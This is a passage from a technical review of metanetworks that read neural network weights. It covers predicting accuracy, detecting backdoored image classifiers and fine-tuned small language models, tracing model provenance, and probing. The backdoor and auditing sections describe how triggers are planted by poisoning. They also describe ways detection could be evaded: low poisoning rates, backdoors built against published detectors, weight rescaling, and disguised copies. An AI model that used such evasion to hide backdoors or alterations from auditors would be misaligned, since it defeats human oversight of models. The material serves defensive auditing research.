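| SANE | 0.584 | 0.633 | not tested | not tested |
| Flat GMN | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| H-GMN, two levels | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.862 | not tested |
| H-GMN, two levels, row-column | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.863 |
| H-GMN, three levels | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.927 | not tested |
| H-GMN, three levels, row-column | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.849 |

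On the CIFAR-100 ViTs, the best H-GMN ordered about 97% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% for StatNN and 90% for the flat GMN. On ResNet-18, its advantage over the flat GMN was large when training data were scarce, but almost disappeared when both used all the training data.

The SANE results suggest that built-in structure helps when data is limited. The flat GMN trained on a tenth of the networks did better than SANE trained on all of them. But SANE might do much better with more data. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute its low scores mainly to the training set, which was about a fifth as large as the one in SANE's original experiments.

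An H-GMN with no more parameters than the flat GMN still reached a τ of 0.936 on the CIFAR-100 ViTs, so size does not explain the H-GMN's advantage. On much smaller transformers trained on MNIST, a flat GMN could use more rounds without running out of memory. Going from two rounds to eight raised its τ from 0.856 to 0.916, about the same as the H-GMN's 0.919, but training took 8.1 hours instead of 3.5. The H-GMN's benefit on these smaller networks therefore came mostly from moving information between distant layers efficiently.

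Another variant skipped the round on the full graph and pooled the ResNet-18 weights immediately. Its τ was 0.851 with a tenth of the data and 0.898 with all of it, as good as before. This variant cannot match incoming weights to outgoing weights, for the same reason that StatNN cannot. Predicting accuracy on this zoo therefore seems to depend on the distribution of weights in each layer and on how the layers relate to one another, and to benefit little from the wiring of individual neurons.

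A second target was robustness, measured by how often each network misclassified images with 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The team divided the errors for each type by those of a reference network and averaged the results. With all the ResNet-18 training data, τ was 0.864 for StatNN, 0.632 for SANE, 0.867 for the flat GMN and 0.870 for the best H-GMN. With a tenth of the data, StatNN was the best predictor, at 0.847. The H-GMN had a clearer advantage on the ViTs, at 0.938 compared with 0.899 for StatNN and 0.873 for the flat GMN.

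### Unfamiliar networks

The ViT scores overstate how well the H-GMN would handle networks fine-tuned from an unfamiliar pretrained model. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model appeared in both the training and the test data, so a metanetwork could do well partly by recognising the pretrained model. The team retrained the metanetworks without the networks fine-tuned from one of the five pretrained models, then tested them on those networks. The H-GMN's τ was only 0.203, compared with 0.109 for the flat GMN and 0.003 for StatNN. None of them predicted the accuracies better than a constant guess at the group's average.

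Larger networks were also difficult to rank. After training on ViTs with at most 48 million parameters, the metanetworks had to rank ViTs with 60 to 86 million. StatNN did best, with a τ of 0.445, while the H-GMN fell to 0.207 and the flat GMN to 0.079. The larger ViTs were also much more accurate than most of the training networks, so the metanetworks had to extrapolate in accuracy as well as in size.

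### A target with a known formula

Nobody knows the exact rule that connects a network's weights to its accuracy. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore also chose a target they could compute from the weights, based on an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input.

For an MLP with ReLU, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In the four-weight network, the first matrix has spectral norm √2 and the second √13, so the bound is √26, or about 5.1. The true Lipschitz constant is 3, the steepest slope of the function.

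For a ResNet, the formula also has to account for the residual connections:

bound = ‖W_first‖ · Π_b (s_b + Π_l ‖W_{b,l}‖) · ‖W_last‖.

Here b runs over the residual blocks and l over the convolutional layers in a block, while s_b is the most that the block's residual connection can stretch its input, or 1 if the connection only copies it. The team computed each norm by flattening the convolutional filter array into an ordinary matrix, so the result is not a guaranteed bound, but it is still an exact target for the metanetwork.

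All the metanetworks in this test had about the same number of parameters and ran three rounds of messages. The flat GMN ran all three on the full graph, while the three-level H-GMN ran one round on each of the neuron, layer and block graphs. The H-GMN performed about as well as the flat GMN with a fifth of the training data, and it ran twice as fast.

The test favours the H-GMN because the formula combines layers and blocks in the same way as its pooling. The test is therefore good evidence that a matching structure reduces the need for data, but weaker evidence about properties without this structure. The target is also a property of the weights. Rescaling the four-weight network to (10, −1, 0.2, 3) raises the bound from 5.1 to 30.2, so a scale-invariant metanetwork could not predict it.

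### Detecting backdoors

A backdoor makes a network misbehave only when a particular trigger is in its input, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each of three attacks:

- BadNets puts a small white patch in the corner of the image.
- Blended adds the same patch but makes it mostly transparent.
- WaNet warps the whole image slightly and smoothly.

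Each backdoored network was trained on data in which between 5% and 50% of the images had the trigger added and their labels changed to one target class. Each also had a clean twin trained with the same settings and random seed. Both twins were always in the same data split, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the settings.

The table gives the AUROC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones. In the last column, a single detector had to distinguish clean networks from networks backdoored by any of the three attacks.

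| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | All four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Flat GMN | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.959 |
| H-GMN, two levels | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| H-GMN, graph transformer on layers | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The best H-GMN was nearly perfect on every attack. The flat GMN did no better than guessing on Blended and WaNet, and on Blended it labelled every test network as backdoored. But it did well when trained on all the attacks together, so its graph probably contained the evidence, and the model didn't learn to use it when trained on each attack separately.

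StatNN uses only summary statistics of each layer, yet it did far better than the flat GMN on two attacks, so detecting these backdoors did not require information about how individual neurons connect. The H-GMN's advantage over StatNN is clearer in the share of backdoored networks each detector caught. For BadNets, StatNN caught 77.5% and the best H-GMN caught 99.2%.

The experiment doesn't show whether detection requires built-in symmetry. The outputs of StatNN, the flat GMN and the H-GMN don't depend on the order of the neurons, and the experiment didn't include SANE or any other detector without built-in symmetry.

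A real audit would be harder. Every attack in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the experiment did not measure detection of unfamiliar attacks. An attacker could poison less than 5% of the images, which might leave a weaker trace, or use a published detector to design a backdoor that evades it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues caution that a negative result does not guarantee that a model is safe.

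### Training on narrow networks and reading wide ones

A metanetwork that worked on networks much wider than its training examples would avoid most of the cost of building a large model zoo. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed the transferable graph metanetwork, which changes graph metanetworks to make this transfer more likely.

Networks of different widths can compute the same function. For example, one can double the width of a hidden layer by copying every neuron with its incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights. Doing this to the four-weight network gives incoming weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1, 1.5, 1.5), and the network still computes 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x).

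An ordinary GMN can give different predictions for the two networks, because its sums grow with the number of neurons and the individual weights shrink. Three changes make it invariant to this kind of duplication:

- It multiplies each weight by the number of neurons that feed into that layer.
- It averages the messages that reach a node instead of adding them.
- In the read-out, it averages over each hidden layer separately.

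The effect is visible in a simple calculation on the outgoing weights:

| Network | Outgoing weights | Sum of squares | After multiplying by width | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | 13 | 4, 6 | 26 |
| Neurons copied, weights split evenly | 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 6.5 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 26 |
| Neurons copied, weights split unevenly | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 13 | 8, 0, 12, 0 | 52 |

With the changes, the metanetwork gives the same result for the original network and the evenly split copy. The changes are not enough to make it ignore an uneven split, even though the unevenly split network also computes the same function. The two copies of a neuron have identical outputs, so only the total of their outgoing weights matters.

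The modified GMN also lacks a useful form of continuity. Networks that compute nearly the same function should receive nearly the same prediction, but a metanetwork that processes each weight separately may not ensure this. Consider a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix whose entries are all 1/1,024 or −1/1,024, with every pair of rows orthogonal. The matrix shrinks every vector to 1/32 of its length, so it has almost the same effect as a matrix of zeros. But multiplying the entries by the width makes the mean of their squares 1, compared with 0 for the zero matrix.

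Ma and colleagues solve both problems with a matrix-product GMN. It uses a weight only to multiply the features of the neuron at the other end of the connection:

message from j to i = (n·W_ij)·A·h_j,

where n is the number of sending neurons and A is a learned matrix. Averaging the messages cancels n and leaves the sum of W_ij·A·h_j over the sending neurons. This is the same kind of multiplication that the input network performs in its own forward pass. In the example, all three networks give the output node 2·A·h_A + 3·A·h_B, where h_A and h_B are the features of the original hidden neurons.

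This guarantee holds for any way of splitting the weights if messages travel only forwards, but the splits must satisfy an extra condition if messages also travel backwards. At a fixed width, the matrix-product GMN can probably express fewer targets than an ordinary GMN, although it did not perform worse in any of the experiments.

### Why the training of the wide networks matters

Duplicating neurons is a convenient way to make wide test networks, but real wide networks are trained separately. Ma and colleagues trained metanetworks on MNIST INRs with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and tested them on INRs with up to 1,024, almost 43 times as many. For Fashion-MNIST INRs and for CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the largest test networks were 32 times as wide as the training networks.

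The team trained the input networks in two ways. One used the defaults in PyTorch, a common software library. The other used the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to a network's width so that networks of different widths develop similarly during training. With the AdamW optimiser, for instance, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the weights between hidden layers. The two methods matched at the smallest width, so the metanetworks had the same kind of training data under both, and only the wider test networks differed.

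On every dataset, the matrix-product GMN transferred best and the ordinary GMN worst. All the designs did much better on networks trained with μP. Combining the matrix-product GMN with μP kept the scores almost constant across the whole range of widths, while the scores fell visibly without either one.

Making a metanetwork invariant to duplicated neurons can improve the scale of its predictions more than their order. For the widest CIFAR-10 CNNs trained with μP, a forward-only ScaleGMN ranked the networks fairly well (τ = 0.761), but its predicted accuracies were worse than guessing the mean accuracy every time (R² = −1.45). Adding the invariance raised R² to 0.71 and left τ almost unchanged, at 0.756. The original model would therefore have been good enough for choosing the best of several networks, but not for estimating their accuracy.

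Part of the difference between the two training methods came from the input networks. With the standard method, the widest INRs reproduced their images less well, even though Ma and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each width. They consider this decline too small to explain all of the drop in the metanetworks' accuracy.

To explain the rest, they prove that, for MLPs trained with μP, a matrix-product GMN's error at any larger width approaches its error at the training width as the training width grows. For MLPs with one hidden layer, the proof applies to any target that changes smoothly with the function the MLP computes. For deeper MLPs, it requires a stronger assumption, such as that a matrix-product GMN can represent the target exactly. The proof relies on μP bringing the trained weights of MLPs of different widths close together, by a measure relevant to the metanetwork. With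 the standard method, the corresponding measure of the weights' size grows with the square root of the width even before training.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the wide networks were trained with the same data, optimiser and number of steps as the narrow ones, with settings adjusted according to μP. A developer could plan for this when building a family of models, but an auditor who downloads an undocumented network usually cannot check it. The method covers only changes in width, and transfer to deeper networks remains an open problem. The experiments did not include transformers.

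### Running the network instead of reading it

Probing methods avoid the symmetries altogether. They run every input network on the same probes, as some graph metanetworks do, but predict from its outputs alone. If f is the input network and p₁ to p_k are the probes, the prediction is

C(f(p₁), …, f(p_k)),

where C is an ordinary MLP. Training adjusts both C and the probes. Two probes, x = 1 and x = −1, are enough to separate the main examples based on the four-weight network. The original, the reordered copy and the rescaled copy all give (2, 3), and the network with its outgoing weights swapped gives (3, 2). Probing is invariant to every change that preserves the function, including any symmetries that nobody has discovered yet.

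Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, argue for probing by comparing it with analyzing unknown software. Analysts can study a program's code or run the program and watch what it does, and running it often works better. A trained prober also needs only the outputs of a new network, so it can test a model whose owner keeps the weights private.

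Simple probing matched or beat graph metanetworks on several standard tasks, but learned probes were no better than random ones. On Fashion-MNIST INRs, 128 learned probes gave 80.8% accuracy, while 128 random ones gave 85.6%. The learned probes appeared to overfit the training networks.

Their improved method, ProbeGen, produces all the probes with one shared generator. Each probe is p_i = G(z_i), where z_i is a short learned list of numbers and G is a stack of linear layers with no activations between them. For image classifiers, the layers are convolutional, which encourages probes with some local structure. Sharing G and keeping it linear both reduce overfitting. The table compares ProbeGen with StatNN and with NG-T, the transformer version of the neural graph. The first two result columns give accuracy on INRs, and the last two give τ for CNNs.

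| Method | Probes | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | Small CNN Zoo, CIFAR-10 | CNN Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| NG-T | 0 | 92.3 | 72.7 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| NG-T | 128 | 97.6 | 74.5 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Simple probing | 128 | 95.5 | 80.8 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 98.4 | 87.7 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

With the same number of probes, ProbeGen also needed about 3,000 times less computation than NG-T on the MNIST INRs and 28 times less on the small CNNs. Its scores on the INRs are slightly higher than the 98.2% and 85.3% that Kozyra and Bronstein's design later reached from the weights alone. However, as with NG-T's probes, running an INR reveals pixels of the stored image, and a person can often recognise the digits from ProbeGen's 128 points.

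The accuracy predictions are also partly interpretable. Accurate CNNs tended to produce more confident outputs on the probes than inaccurate ones, which spread their probabilities more evenly across the classes. A predictor using only the entropy of these outputs reached a τ of 0.877 on the CNN Wild Park, higher than NG-T without probes. Entropy also gives a simple reason for the prediction, which a graph metanetwork's features do not.

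Probing uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so these must have the same meaning for every network, which rules out a collection of classifiers with different classes. For the same reason, probing cannot label or edit individual weights. Training a prober also requires running many input networks and computing gradients through them, which Kahana and colleagues expect to be difficult for large models. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report that Horwitz and colleagues (2025) instead feed learned probes to a single layer.

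For audits, a more serious limit is that probes can miss behaviour that they do not trigger, a risk that Ma and colleagues also note. Suppose someone adds a third hidden neuron to the four-weight network, so that it computes

2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) + 100·ReLU(x − 5).

The outputs are unchanged for every x up to 5, so a prober that uses only x = 1 and x = −1 cannot detect the change, however well its classifier is trained. The change is visible in the weights, which include an additional neuron with a bias of −5 and an outgoing weight of 100. The backdoor experiment on ResNet-18 did not include a probing method, so it does not measure how often probes would miss a real trigger.

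## Auditing small language models from their weights

In October 2026, Wolanowsky and colleagues presented Graph Metanetworks for Transformers (GMT), which respect the main symmetries of a complete language model and accept models of different depths and widths. They tested GMT on three questions that an auditor might ask: what text a model learned from, whether someone fine-tuned it afterwards, and which weights the fine-tuning changed.

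### The symmetries of a language model

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a character) from the tokens before it. An embedding matrix E turns each token into a row of d numbers, called features. A sequence of blocks then updates the features. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, a small MLP that processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the features, so the same d features, called the residual stream, run through the whole model. A normalisation step before each layer adjusts the scale of the features. At the end, an unembedding matrix F turns the features into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

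The order of the vocabulary is arbitrary. Reordering the rows of E and the columns of F in the same way only renumbers the tokens, and the model makes the same predictions under the new numbering.

The features of the residual stream can also come in any order, but every block has to use the same order, as with any residual connection. Reordering the features with a permutation matrix P multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by Pᵀ on the left and every matrix that writes to it by P on the right, and the two factors cancel. Within each feed-forward layer, the hidden neurons have the usual permutation symmetry of an MLP.

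An attention layer consists of several heads. If the rows of X are the tokens' features, one head outputs

softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_k) · X W_V W_O.

The query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V have d rows and d_k columns, where d_k is usually far smaller than d. The output matrix W_O has d_k rows and d columns. The layer uses the product W_Q W_Kᵀ to score every pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into averaging weights. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter.

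The query and key matrices affect the result only through W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only through W_V W_O. Each pair therefore has a general-linear symmetry. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_Q G and W_K with W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged. The following table combines all these symmetries, where Π reorders the vocabulary, S reorders the feed-forward neurons, and each head has its own invertible matrices G and N.

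| Component | Weights | After the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | E | ΠᵀEP |
| Normalisation scale and shift | γ, β | γP, βP |
| Query and key | W_Q, W_K | PᵀW_Q G, PᵀW_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ |
| Value and output | W_V, W_O | PᵀW_V N, N⁻¹W_O P |
| Feed-forward | W₁, W₂ | PᵀW₁S, SᵀW₂P |
| Unembedding | F | PᵀFΠ |

A head with d = d_k = 2 shows how the general-linear symmetry works. The third row uses G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

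| Version | W_Q | W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [[1, 0], [2, 1]] | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [3, 1]] |
| Columns swapped in both | [[0, 1], [1, 2]] | [[1, 1], [1, 0]] | [[1, 0], [3, 1]] |
| Multiplied by G and (G⁻¹)ᵀ | [[1, 1], [2, 3]] | [[0, 1], [−1, 1]] | [[1, 0], [3, 1]] |
| Columns swapped in W_Q only | [[0, 1], [1, 2]] | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | [[1, 1], [3, 2]] |

The first three versions compute the same attention scores, but no reordering turns the first into the third. G contains d_k² freely chosen numbers, so for d = 768 and d_k = 64, a pair of matrices with 98,304 weights can vary in 4,096 independent ways without changing what the model computes.

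### What earlier metanetworks missed

The first graph metanetworks, by Lim and colleagues and by Kofinas and colleagues, used one set of nodes for the query, key and value dimensions of all heads. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* illustrates the problem using an attention layer with six dimensions, three for each of two heads. Swapping dimension 3 in one head with dimension 4 in the other gives the same graph but usually changes the layer's output. The graph also misses a real symmetry, because a head's query–key dimensions can be reordered independently of its value–output dimensions, but sharing nodes requires the same reordering for both.

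Lim and colleagues suggested labelling each head with its index. This would prevent exchanges between heads but also make the metanetwork sensitive to their arbitrary order. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* instead adds a node for each head and separates the two sets of dimensions. This gives the correct permutations within each block, but not the general-linear symmetry or the link between the embedding and the unembedding.

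In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) built the general-linear symmetry into Transformer-NFN. They proved that reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices are the only symmetries of a multi-head attention layer if the query–key and value–output products have full rank and no two heads have the same query–key product. The main step of the proof shows that the outputs of heads with different query–key products can cancel for every input only if every value–output product is zero.

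For predictions, Transformer-NFN uses the entries of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. It doesn't use individual entries of the four attention matrices because no weighted sum of them stays the same for every choice of G. The team tested the design on more than 125,000 small transformers, each with two blocks of two heads. Its τ for predicting accuracy was 0.905 on MNIST and 0.910 on news topics, compared with 0.881 and 0.841 for StatNN. Among networks with more than 80% accuracy, its τ exceeded the best baseline's by 0.004 on MNIST and 0.018 on news topics. Leaving out the embedding and the final classifier lowered τ by at most 0.003, so the blocks contained nearly all the useful information.

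Transformer-NFN works on only one architecture, and its formal description of a block has no residual connections. It therefore treats reordering the output of each block's attention layer independently as a symmetry. This would be false in a language model, because the layer adds its output to the residual stream, whose order is already fixed.

### Two graphs for one model

Both versions of GMT represent each feature of the residual stream by a new node after every layer and join the successive nodes with coupling edges, which carry no weight. Ordinary weight edges connect every node in one layer to every node in the next, so on their own they would allow the nodes in each layer to be reordered independently. Coupling edges join only nodes that represent the same feature, so the layers must be reordered together. They also link each token's node at the embedding to its node at the unembedding.

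The exact version, GMT-GL, gives each head d nodes, with the entries of W_Q W_Kᵀ on the edges entering them and the entries of W_V W_O on the edges leaving them. Any G or N cancels in these products before the metanetwork receives them. An extra node for each head connects to all of the head's other nodes, so that they can only move to another head together.

The compact version, GMT-P, gives every weight its own edge. A path through a head follows W_Q, W_Kᵀ, W_V and W_O in turn, with d_k nodes between the query and key matrices and another d_k between the value and output matrices. GMT-P respects permutations of these dimensions but not transformations by other invertible matrices. In the numerical example, it treats the first two versions as identical and the third as different.

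Respecting the full group makes the graph much larger. For d = 768 and d_k = 64, each product has 768² = 589,824 entries, while the two matrices multiplied to form it have 2·768·64 = 98,304 weights in total. With 12 heads, which is usual for these sizes, one attention layer has about 14.2 million edges in GMT-GL and 2.4 million in GMT-P. Twelve such layers would give GMT-GL about 170 million edges, more than eight times as many as the vision-transformer graph that strained a flat graph metanetwork's memory.

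If a layer has h heads and d_k = d/h, GMT-GL has h/2 attention edges per weight. The models in the experiments had at most four heads, so GMT-GL never had more than two edges per weight.

Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two models give the same graph exactly when a symmetry relates their weights. The theorem covers both versions, with permutations replacing G and N for GMT-P.

For GMT-GL, the "only if" part requires W_Q and W_K to have rank d_k in every head, and W_V and W_O to have the full rank that their size allows. The proof then recovers G from the old and new key matrices:

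G = W_Kᵀ W_K′ (W_K′ᵀ W_K′)⁻¹.

Without full rank, different weights can have the same product even if no invertible matrix relates them. For instance, if W_Q is zero, the product is zero whatever W_K contains, but no invertible matrix turns a non-zero W_K into zero. GMT-P does not require full rank because its edges carry the original weights.

### Predicting the training corpus

For the first task, the team trained 3,000 language models on mixtures of Shakespeare, simple children's stories (TinyStories) and Wikipedia. The models had about 91,000 to 150,000 parameters, three or five blocks, and a shared vocabulary of 64 characters. Every model received the same amount of text, but the team drew the proportions of each mixture at random, with all mixtures equally likely. The metanetworks had to predict the three proportions.

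One measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_i · log(p_i / p̂_i),

where p_i is the true proportion of corpus i and p̂_i is the prediction. It is 0 for a perfect prediction. The other measure is the average error per proportion, in percentage points. In the table, the constant guess is the expected score for always answering one third for each corpus, calculated from the way the team drew the mixtures. DeepSets treats the weights as an unordered set, and the augmented MLP trained on copies transformed by random symmetries.

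| Method | KL | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.265 | 19.8 |
| DeepSets | 0.268 | 19.7 |
| MLP | 0.264 | 19.5 |
| MLP with augmentation | 0.272 | 19.9 |
| Earlier GMN | 0.170 | 14.4 |
| GMT-P | 0.124 | 12.1 |
| GMT-GL | 0.124 | 11.9 |

The methods without a graph learned essentially nothing, while GMT's KL was less than half that of the constant guess. GMT's predictions are still rough. If the true mixture is 80% Shakespeare, 15% stories and 5% Wikipedia, a prediction of 62%, 27% and 11% has an average error of 12 points.

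The three graph metanetworks used the same graph neural network, so the gap between GMT and the earlier GMN comes from the graphs. Part of the gap could come from the embedding, which the earlier graph leaves out, but GMT stayed clearly ahead when the team removed the embedding and unembedding from every graph. The general-linear symmetry made no measurable difference.

In a comparison on 500 models of one architecture, both versions of GMT had a KL of 0.204 and Transformer-NFN had 0.294. Transformer-NFN probably had too little data to learn the task, since its score is worse than the expected score of the constant guess. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the two designs would compare with more data.

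Treating the vocabulary order as arbitrary may have made the task harder than necessary. All 3,000 models number the characters in the same way, but GMT's nodes aren't labeled with the characters they represent. A metanetwork with these labels could use, for example, how likely a model is to predict a line break, which is common in a play and rare in an encyclopedia. The vocabulary symmetry is useful for comparing models with different token lists, but it discards evidence when the list is known, and an auditor who has a model's weights normally has its token list too.

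### Detecting fine-tuning

For the other two tasks, the team trained 4,000 models with 3.8 to 5.1 million parameters on Shakespeare, each from a different random start. They then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia with low-rank adapters, which learn a restricted change to a weight matrix, and merged the changes into the weights. Each block has four matrices that could change: a joint query–key–value matrix, the attention output matrix and two feed-forward matrices. The team selected each with probability one half.

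The metanetworks had to identify the fine-tuned models and, within those models, the changed weights. GMT-GL could not perform the second task because its edges do not correspond to single weights.

| Method | Fine-tuned models: AUROC | Accuracy | Changed weights: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.624 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.759 |
| MLP with augmentation | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.780 | 0.759 |
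| DeepSets | 0.578 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.759 |
| Earlier GMN | 0.936 | 0.837 | 0.974 | 0.904 |
| GMT-P | 0.950 | 0.848 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| GMT-GL | 0.956 | 0.861 | not applicable | not applicable |

Metanetworks that read weights as graphs did far better on both tasks than those that read them as flat lists. On whole models, GMT improved only slightly on the earlier GMN, and each score comes from a single training run. On changed weights, GMT-P cut the error rate from 9.6% to 4.8%.

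These experiments left out the embedding and unembedding, which fine-tuning did not change. In the remaining blocks, GMT-P has the same permutation symmetries as the graph in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*. Wolanowsky and colleagues did not test that graph separately, so the 2024 correction may account for most of GMT-P's advantage.

The third task, finding the changed weights, is also coarse. A low-rank change normally alters every entry of the matrix it applies to, so all the weights in a matrix have the same label. The task therefore amounts to about 24 yes-or-no decisions per model, four for each of the six blocks.

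An accuracy of 86% would be too low for screening a repository. If 50 of 1,000 models had undisclosed fine-tuning and the detector were equally accurate on models with and without it, it would flag about 43 of the 50 altered models and about 133 of the 950 unaltered ones. About three out of four warnings would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false warnings but miss more of the altered models.

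### What the test models leave out

Wolanowsky and colleagues describe their tasks as small-scale proxies for auditing. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 1,400 times as large as the largest one they tested. The fine-tuned models also differed from the others only in their additional training on Wikipedia with one kind of adapter, so a detector could have learned to recognise traces of Wikipedia, the adapter or longer training. Models trained on Shakespeare for longer, or on Wikipedia from the start, would help separate these explanations.

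The experiments do not include StatNN or any other baseline based on layer statistics, although StatNN nearly matched the best metanetwork at detecting backdoors in image classifiers. GMT can also use the distribution of the weights, because its read-out takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the edge features. Low-rank changes might be visible in a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The scores therefore show that the graphs contain evidence of fine-tuning, but not that detecting it requires information about how the neurons connect.

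GMT also omits some symmetries. A model's function stays the same if the scale and shift that a normalisation step applies to one feature are doubled and the next layer's weights on that feature are halved. Some activations also allow the feed-forward neurons to be rescaled. Either change alters the graph and could help someone avoid detection. Wolanowsky and colleagues suggest converting the weights to a standard scale first, but have not tested this.

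For many current models, GMT has the opposite problem. Most leading open-weight models use rotary positional encoding, which rotates the queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. The score between tokens at positions m and n becomes

x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where R_{m−n} is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that this removes most of the query–key symmetry. The rotation acts on pairs of dimensions, and only a rotation and a rescaling of each pair still cancel. For d_k = 64, this leaves 64 free numbers per head instead of 4,096. The value–output symmetry survives in full.

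In the numerical example, at a distance where R is a quarter turn, [[0, −1], [1, 0]], the original matrices give W_Q R W_Kᵀ = [[−1, −1], [−1, −2]], while the version multiplied by G gives [[−1, −2], [−2, −5]]. GMT-GL would represent these two heads with the same graph even though they compute different functions. GMT-P has a similar fault because reordering the query–key dimensions is no longer a symmetry either. Both graphs would need to record which dimensions form a pair and how fast each pair rotates.

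### Provenance questions about real models

GMT examines one model at a time and infers changes without access to the original. Auditors of real models can often compare a model with its original, because most published variants descend from a small number of known base models. If an auditor has the right base model and nobody has disguised the variant, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly which weights changed. It is harder to determine which models are related, which came first, and whether someone has hidden the connection.

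*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the arbitrary order of neurons to test whether two models are related. Fine-tuning usually leaves neurons in place, so neuron 17 of a derived model resembles neuron 17 of its base. Between two independently trained models, the best matches fall in random positions. The test matches the neurons by similarity and calculates how likely the resulting order would be by chance. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it detected all 69 related pairs. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. A permutation-invariant metanetwork that reads one model at a time cannot use this evidence, because it ignores the order of neurons.

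The basic test fails if the neurons are shuffled, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a version that aligns the two models first. This version doesn't guarantee exact probabilities, but it can compare models of different sizes and trace individual layers. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models came from.

Another way to handle disguised copies is to compare products of matrices, as GMT-GL does within attention. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden neurons of each block, which cancels any reordering or rescaling of those neurons. If M is the product, they compare

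M − (tr(M)/d)·I

between the two models. The subtraction removes a pattern that independently trained models also share. On small test models, the score separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models without error, and it did not change when the team disguised the copies. In a test on public models, it correctly identified three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models. However, the guarantee covers only the hidden neurons. Reordering the residual stream turns M into PᵀMP, which moves its entries and can lower the score.

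Neither test shows which model came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer this using a third model from the same family. Suppose two models are fine-tuned from one parent, and their weight changes are equally large and unrelated in direction. The differences from the parent to its two children then have a cosine of 0, while the differences from one child to the parent and to the other child have a cosine of about 0.71. When two models are compared this way, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. Across 176 language models from 16 families, this rule correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs, judged by the ancestry their publishers declared.

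None of these methods requires training a metanetwork, but all of them need at least one other model for comparison. A metanetwork could be more useful when no related model is available, or for questions that ancestry does not answer, such as what data a developer used. Training it would require many models with known answers. Wolanowsky and colleagues could create 3,000 because each was tiny, but creating that many models the size of current language models would be far too expensive. The metanetwork would have to learn from published models instead, and their documentation may be incomplete or wrong in the cases that most need an audit.

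## Readers that answer in words or code

Equivariant metanetworks output numbers, labels or new weights. An auditor who learns that a model has a backdoor score of 0.97 still does not know what triggers the backdoor or what it does. An interpretation would describe the model in words or code that a person can read and test. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that a network's weights and architecture fully specify its behaviour on every possible input, and asks why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into interpretations. Several teams have now tried this, mostly without built-in symmetry.

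### Recovering programs from compiled weights

Researchers can produce training examples with known interpretations by writing each explanation first and building a network from it. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions to read, as an attention pattern does, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, as an attention head does. Other operations act on each position separately, like a feed-forward layer.

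For example, a RASP program can compute what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each token as 1 or 0, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages the marks:

| Token | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

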